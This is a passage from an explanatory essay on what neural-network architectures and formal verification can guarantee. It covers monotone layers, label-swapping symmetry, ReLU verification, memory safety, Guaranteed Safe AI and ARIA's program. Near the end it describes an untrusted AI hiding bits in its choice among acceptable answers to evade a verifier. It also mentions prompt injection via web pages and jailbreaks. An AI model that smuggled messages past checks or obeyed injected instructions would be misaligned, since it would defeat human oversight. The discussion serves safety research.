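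F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah),

where g is a network with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations, and AA⁺ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by A gives

AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah).

If h′ is at least as high as h on every axis, then Ah ≤ Ah′ and g(Ah) ≤ g(Ah′), so F(h′) is at least as high as F(h) on every axis. Each feed-forward layer has this property by construction.

The proof does not cover the whole model, and Cooper and colleagues do not claim that it does. They leave attention and normalization unconstrained, and either can reverse the order. For example, scaling a vector to length 1 turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8) and (4, 4) into about (0.71, 0.71), so raising the first entry lowers the second.

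The axes also get their meaning from training. Cooper and colleagues propose taking them from probes, which are simple models trained to tell weaker prompts from stronger ones, or from separate classifiers. In the paper's examples, the stronger prompt is also the longer one, so a probe trained on such pairs might measure length. The theorem would then hold for length rather than for the intended concept.

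The experiments used T5-small, a model with about 60 million weights, to summarize news articles. An attack replaced up to five tokens in each article, choosing replacements that should increase the model's loss the most. It counted as successful if performance worsened by more than 10%. (The paper defines this once by the quality of the summary and once by the loss.) The results cover 100 articles:

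| Model | Successful attacks | Average degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 69% | 21.3% |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary layers | 63% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned, monotone layers | 19% | 5.2% |

The paper's abstract compares 69% with 19%, but 63% is a fairer baseline than 69% because the original model did not have the same additional training. The difference is still large, and the monotone model lost little quality. On a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, it scored 24.2 and its fine-tuned counterpart 25.0. A second attack, which put the same text in front of every article, hardly affected any of the models.

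The cause of the improvement is less clear. The new layers can respond only to positions along the chosen axes, and this restriction might itself explain some of the improvement. A comparison with layers of the same form but with weights of either sign would separate this effect from that of monotonicity, but the paper does not report one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that monotone layers weaken the gradients that the attack uses to choose replacements. If so, harmful replacements might still exist, and a stronger attack might find them, as happened with early defenses of image classifiers.

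The introduction discusses jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse, but the experiments do not test refusals. The 19% therefore measures how often small changes to an article spoil a summary.

### The case for partial structure

These architectures can have benefits even without a complete guarantee. When Koh and colleagues corrected two concepts per x-ray, the typical error in predicted severity fell from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. In another test, they pasted images of each bird species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test images, while the bottleneck networks misclassified 48 to 50%. Several species share each concept, so the background was a less useful clue to the concepts than to the species. Koh and colleagues add that an arbitrary set of concepts would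 not necessarily have this effect.

Concepts with a fixed place are also easy to remove. Sun and colleagues deleted the concept "overpriced" from a classifier of Yelp reviews, which changed the classification of 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as containing a complaint about the price, so the deletion mostly affected the intended reviews.

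The alternative is to train an ordinary network and look for concepts in it afterwards. Guide Labs objects that a probe can find information that the network never uses, whereas the contributions in Steerling-8B are part of the calculation that produces the output. The company reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a partial explanation from an accurate model may still be more useful than one from a much less accurate model, and that experts also explain their decisions only partially.

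Cooper and colleagues compare their design to monotone logic circuits, which allow negation only at the inputs. In their model, a feed-forward layer cannot turn a stronger signal into a weaker one along the chosen axes. Someone investigating such a reversal could therefore focus on attention and normalization.

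## Why the guarantees stop at mathematical structure

The architectures described so far guarantee facts about numbers, positions, directions and distances. Any meaning these facts had beyond the mathematics came from training or from a person who had decided what a number stood for. People give several separate explanations for this limit, some stronger than others: the labels on a network's outputs are interchangeable, nobody can write "harmful" as a formula, or certain theorems restrict what any computer can check.

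### Swapping two labels

Suppose a classifier reads a message and returns one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe". Its last layer multiplies a vector h, which the earlier layers compute, by a weight matrix with one row per label. If h = (2, 1), the "safe" row is (1, 0) and the "unsafe" row is (0, 3), the scores are 2 and 3, so the answer is "unsafe". Exchanging the two rows makes the scores 3 and 2, so the answer becomes "safe". The new matrix is just another setting of the weights, so the two networks have the same architecture. (If the layer has biases, they change places too.)

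The architecture cannot guarantee the label of any input. A guarantee that some message is labeled "unsafe" would have to hold for both networks, but one of them labels the message "safe".

Suppose that for every network f in the hypothesis class and every reordering σ of the labels, the network that computes f and then applies σ is also in the class. Then any claim that holds for every network in the class also holds with its labels reordered, because undoing the reordering on a network's output gives another member of the class, which satisfies the original claim. A guarantee that messages about poison are labeled "unsafe" would therefore also guarantee that they are labeled "safe". No network can satisfy both, so the architecture guarantees neither.

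The same reasoning limits the accuracy an architecture can guarantee. Across all the ways to reorder C labels, a network's answer to a given picture becomes each label equally often, so it is right in exactly 1/C of the reorderings. At least one reordered network therefore has an accuracy of 1/C or less. On CIFAR-10 this is 10%, about what networks trained on random labels achieved.

Guarantees that do not mention particular labels still hold when labels' scores are exchanged. If two shifted copies of a picture shared a label before the exchange, they still share one afterward. The exchange also preserves the Euclidean distance between two lists of scores, so Lipschitz bounds and certified radii stay the same.

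Researchers use this symmetry in practice. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) describes a scheme in which the owner of some data shuffles the class labels, reorders the rows of the last layer to match, and sends the result to a server for training. The server can train the network without receiving the true order of the classes, and the owner undoes the shuffle afterwards. *Text2Model* (2022), which generates classifiers from written descriptions of the classes, relies on a similar observation that a classifier for cats and dogs should ideally differ from one for dogs and cats only by an exchange of two weight vectors in the last layer.

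Ordinary training does not favor one label over another either, so a network's information about which label is which comes entirely from the data. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) calls a learning method label-permutation equivariant if reordering the labels in the training data reorders the trained classifier's answers in the same way, apart from chance. Gradient descent has this property if the initial weights of the last layer are drawn independently from the same distribution. For example, suppose such a method trains a network to add two digits and give only the last digit of the sum, but no training problem has the answer 8 or 9. Exchanging 8 and 9 leaves the training data unchanged, so the network is exactly as likely to answer 8 as 9 for 4 + 5.

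### A permuted vocabulary

In a language model, each token has a row of weights in the output layer. Suppose a model answers the question "Is hemlock safe to eat?" with "No". Swapping the rows for "Yes" and "No" makes it answer "Yes". Many models also use these rows for input tokens, so the swap changes how they process those two words in a prompt. But this question contains neither word, so the first word of the reply still changes.

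One can also permute the whole vocabulary in both the model's input and output. The resulting model treats a permuted text exactly as the original model treats the unpermuted one. A guarantee for a standard transformer can therefore refer to the positions of tokens and to whether two tokens are the same, but not to a particular word.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a case in which training preserves this symmetry. The task is to predict sequences whose statistics do not depend on which token is which. If the initial weights are also symmetric, an idealized form of gradient descent keeps them symmetric, and comparisons between tokens in the paper's two-layer model can only test whether the tokens are equal. Real text does not have this symmetry. For example, "hemlock" and "parsley" occur in different sentences, which lets a model learn that one of them is poisonous.

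A convolutional network usually cannot compensate for a permutation of an image's pixels, because its filters combine neighboring pixels. Its guarantees can therefore refer to which pixels are next to each other.

### Fixed parts that break the symmetry

The argument fails if no setting of the weights can exchange the labels, as happens with sign constraints. Suppose a network computes the score w · dose + b, with w ≥ 0, and outputs "unsafe" when the score is positive and "safe" otherwise. Exchanging the labels would require a negative w. The architecture therefore guarantees that raising the dose never changes the output from "unsafe" to "safe", which would be false with the labels exchanged. But it does not guarantee the output for any particular dose. If w = 0, the network outputs "unsafe" for every dose when b = 1 and "safe" for every dose when b = −1.

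A fixed output layer can also break the symmetry. For example, if a layer with no weights outputs "stop" whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light, training cannot swap "stop" and "keep driving". It can still swap the input concepts "pedestrian" and "red light", which is a reasoning shortcut, because the output is the same either way.

A designer can even guarantee by construction that particular inputs get a particular label. For example, a network could use sigmoids to compute two scores between 0 and 1, then add 2 to the "unsafe" score whenever the message contains the word "cyanide". Every such message would then get the label "unsafe", whatever the weights are.

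However, the guarantee depends only on whether a message contains a particular string of letters. It covers a question about why apple seeds contain cyanide, but not a poisoner's message that misspells "cyanide". To guarantee the label for all harmful messages, the designer would need a fixed program that recognizes harm. With such a program, the guarantee would be easy, and the rest of the network would be unnecessary.

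The designer could use a trained classifier with frozen weights as the fixed program. The architecture then guarantees that every message the frozen classifier rejects gets the label "unsafe" for all settings of the remaining weights. This guarantee protects people only as well as the frozen classifier recognizes harm.

Relabeling therefore explains why ordinary networks cannot guarantee meanings, but it does not rule out every architecture. A guarantee about meaning has to come from a part of the architecture that someone specifies and that training cannot change.

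### Requirements without a formula

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai et al., 2018) surveys the properties of neural networks that researchers had written as formulas, including robustness to small changes, monotonicity, and several definitions of fairness. For tasks that imitate human perception, however, Seshia and colleagues considered a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write.

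For a network that detects cars, a formula can require the same answer when a car moves within the picture, because it only has to describe the movement. But a formula for the right answer would have to define what a car looks like.

In a weak sense such a formula exists, but nobody can write it down. If people labeled all 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, the resulting table would specify the task of recognizing handwritten digits in images of that size. The table would have about 10²³⁶ entries.

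Harmful advice is even harder to rule out, because whether advice does harm can depend on facts that are not in the text. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) distinguish a relation between inputs and outputs from a relation between inputs and outcomes in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Suppose two people send a chatbot the same question about a painkiller and get the same reply. The recommended dose may help one of them and injure the other, who has liver disease. No formula over the tokens can separate the two cases, because the tokens are identical.

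One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. A designer might substitute something easier to measure, such as the number of alarming words in a reply, but such a measure tends to become a poor indicator of harm when a model is strongly optimized for it. A model trained to avoid alarming words could give the same dangerous advice in mild language.

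Later work has not removed the problem. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, write that properties of generative models are harder to identify and formalize than those of classifiers. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, attributes the difficulty to the many unlabeled intermediate values in a neural network. Traditional software has named intermediate variables, such as speed or altitude. Without them, it is hard or impossible to verify whether a network has captured a known law about the data.

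One partial way around this is to specify the whole machine instead of the network. Seshia and colleagues describe an automatic braking system that must keep a car more than a distance Δ from every obstacle while it is moving. This requirement is a precise formula that doesn't describe what obstacles look like. But a proof would still have to account for mistakes by the network that detects obstacles. Seshia and colleagues used the formula to derive conditions that showed where to search for failures, but these conditions were not a specification of the network.

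Another way is to use pictures made by a program. A driving simulator renders each picture from a list of cars, pedestrians and their positions. "There is a pedestrian within 10 meters" is a formula over that list, so every rendered picture has a correct answer by definition. The formula does not define an answer for pictures that the simulator cannot produce.

Valentin's example is a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway when the aircraft is up to 10 meters from the center line and up to 15 degrees off course. He assumes that a small set of variables, such as position, time of day and choice of runway, determines the image, and trains a network to recover the position separately from the rest. The system should reject images outside this range. Testing is then needed to check whether the recovered variables mean what they should.

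### What a computer can decide

Some critics of AI guarantees appeal to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem shows that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof depends on the possibility that a program runs forever.

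A ReLU network with fixed weights always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and an algorithm can decide questions about it. Take the network

y = 2 ReLU(x − 1) − 3 ReLU(x − 2), with x between 0 and 4,

and ask whether y can exceed 2.5. Each neuron is either active or inactive, which gives four cases:

- With both inactive, y is 0.
- With only the first active, x is between 1 and 2 and y = 2x − 2, which is at most 2.
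- With both active, x is at least 2 and y = 4 − x, which is also at most 2.
- The second neuron cannot be active alone.

So y never exceeds 2.5. The method works for any ReLU network if linear inequalities describe the inputs and the requirement, because the network is affine in each case and standard algorithms can solve the resulting problem.

The drawback is that a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (more than 10⁹⁰) cases. Better algorithms skip most of them, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. One reason is that neurons can act as logic gates. For example, when x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only if both are 1. A question about a network can therefore encode a logic puzzle for which nobody knows a fast general method.

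According to Dolcetti and colleagues, the networks in the main verification competition have between a few hundred and a few million weights, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. Language models also use exponentials, so the case-by-case method does not apply to them directly. But a model that runs on a real computer and reads texts of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs, so a program could in principle try them all, though in practice it would never finish.

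Rice's theorem applies if a model can write and run programs with unlimited memory, because the combined system can then do anything a program can. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent engineers from designing a particular program together with a proof about it.

The claim "the output never exceeds 2.5" is a formula that a solver can check, but nobody has written a formula for "the reply is never harmful". The two claims differ because of this missing formula, not because of undecidability.

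### The comparison with memory-safe languages

A guarantee can prevent harm even if its definition does not refer to harm. If a program written in a language such as C stores a list of 10 numbers and tries to read the eleventh, it may get whatever is next to the list in memory. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust check that the requested position is within the list and block the read if it is not. This check can stop an attacker from reading a password stored next to the list, although the rule involves only positions and lengths.

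In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind many websites. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was up to 64 kilobytes long, and ask for it back. The server returned the message together with whatever followed it in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Checking the claimed length against the actual length would have stopped the attack, and that check doesn't require a definition of a password.

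Many attacks depend on errors of this kind. Microsoft estimated in 2019 that they caused about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. Google reported in 2024 that their share of Android's vulnerabilities had fallen from 76% in 2019 to 24%, as its engineers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. Google added other defenses in those years, so the languages may not explain the whole decline. Memory-safe languages also cannot prevent errors unrelated to memory, such as a missing password check.

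Most harmful replies don't seem to break any structural rule, so a similar guarantee would not prevent them. A model that explains how to open a lock does the same calculations for a burglar as for an owner who has lost the key. In both cases the causal mask blocks later tokens and the attention weights add up to 1. A jailbreak is also an ordinary input that produces an ordinary output, with nothing that corresponds to the request for an eleventh entry.

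Some kinds of harm do require something that an architecture can block. A model cannot reveal a private file if no connection leads from the file to the reply. Instructions hidden in a web page cannot make an assistant send an email if nothing on the page can influence that command. But an assistant often has to read the page to decide what to write, and cutting the connection would make it useless for that task. Lipschitz bounds can also stop small changes to an image from flipping a classifier's answer. These cases resemble memory safety more closely, but they cover only some of the harms people worry about.

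Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) compares AI safety to computer security, argue that trained networks lack the invariants that security depends on. An invariant is a condition that stays true at every step, such as "every position is within its list". Programmers can write one into code and check that each operation preserves it. Nobody has put "this network does not deceive its users" into a network's weights, and training rewards good behavior only on the examples it includes. An intelligent adversary, or the system itself, may find situations in which the good behavior stops.

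Even if the network has no such invariant, engineers might enforce one outside it.

### A specification outside the network

This is the idea of Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. They do not require any particular architecture, or even that people understand the network. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which predicts what would happen as a result of the AI's output,
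- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model,
- a verifier, which proves that the output meets the specification, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

In many versions, a gatekeeper releases an output only if the verifier approves it. Like a fixed output layer, this restricts the system's outputs whatever the network's weights are. But here the fixed part describes the world, so the specification can refer to outcomes such as an injury.

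Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence. They cite ChatGPT, which its developers evaluated for months before release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. They also cite bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world.

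They consider the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that an AI can only be dangerous if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and in that case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate enough for one successful plan, while a verifier needs one that covers every plan the AI might propose. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

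### Critics and replies

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers two main critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Ammann also co-wrote the original proposal.

Dickson objects that proofs apply to models and not to the physical world, and that the necessary models and measurements are out of reach. Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being precise, for example by giving a limit of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting the exact value. The proof is valid if everything in the model is true, even if the model leaves a lot open. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they differ.

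The backup system also makes the proof easier, because engineers can show that for the next two steps the advanced controller stays where the backup could still take over, instead of showing that it is always safe. This helps with a power plant or a robot, but it is less clear what the backup would be once a chatbot has given someone bad advice.

Much of the dispute concerns machines that make DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. Her test would model each pair of viral and cell-surface proteins on a tiny patch of membrane. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, but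 she accepts such false alarms. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, regards such proposals as far beyond current science. He notes that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown and that the calculations would involve quantum chemistry.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, describes a simpler plan. A safety board would list the allowed sequences, and the machine would make only those. "The sequence is on the list" is a formula that a small program can check, like the rule about positions in memory, but the board alone decides what counts as "safe". This plan is more realistic, but it does much less than a system that can judge any new sequence.

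Ammann also discusses how an untrusted AI might hide a message in answers that pass every check. If 1,024 answers would be acceptable, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. She suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical questions have a unique answer, so she also allows a weaker requirement that limits the number of bits.

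She largely agrees with the critics about chatbots, writing that language is such an open domain that "formally specifying safety seems intractable". She thinks the approach is better suited to areas that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains.

Hatfield-Dodds answered that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He called the approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that less than a year had passed since the proposal, and that its supporters had not promised large projects by then. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism of the argument is still fair, because a verified power grid would be valuable but would not make a general-purpose language model safe to talk to.

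### ARIA's program in 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far is a £59 million program at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The program originally set out to build a gatekeeper for advanced AI and show that it worked in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, was the program's first director.

Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) why he had canceled an £18 million project to develop specialized AI for the program. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went instead to tools for writing and checking proofs.

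Ammann has since become director. Her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), also justifies the change on the grounds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As a precedent, Ammann cites a program run by DARPA, the American defense research agency, in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Verifying software this way used to require a great deal of expert work, and she hopes that AI can do much of it.

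Formal verification suits software security because programmers can often write the requirement as a formula. The formula can still be wrong, and Ammann notes that as AI produces more of the proofs, people must focus on checking the specifications and assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds also favors verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Verified software could limit the damage an AI system can do, because an agent needs vulnerabilities to break into other computers.

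ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces a call for proposals that opened on September 4, 2026. Teams are to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to write proofs that would otherwise take too much work, and a separate team will attack the results. The first deadline is October 31, and the program is due to end in late 2027.
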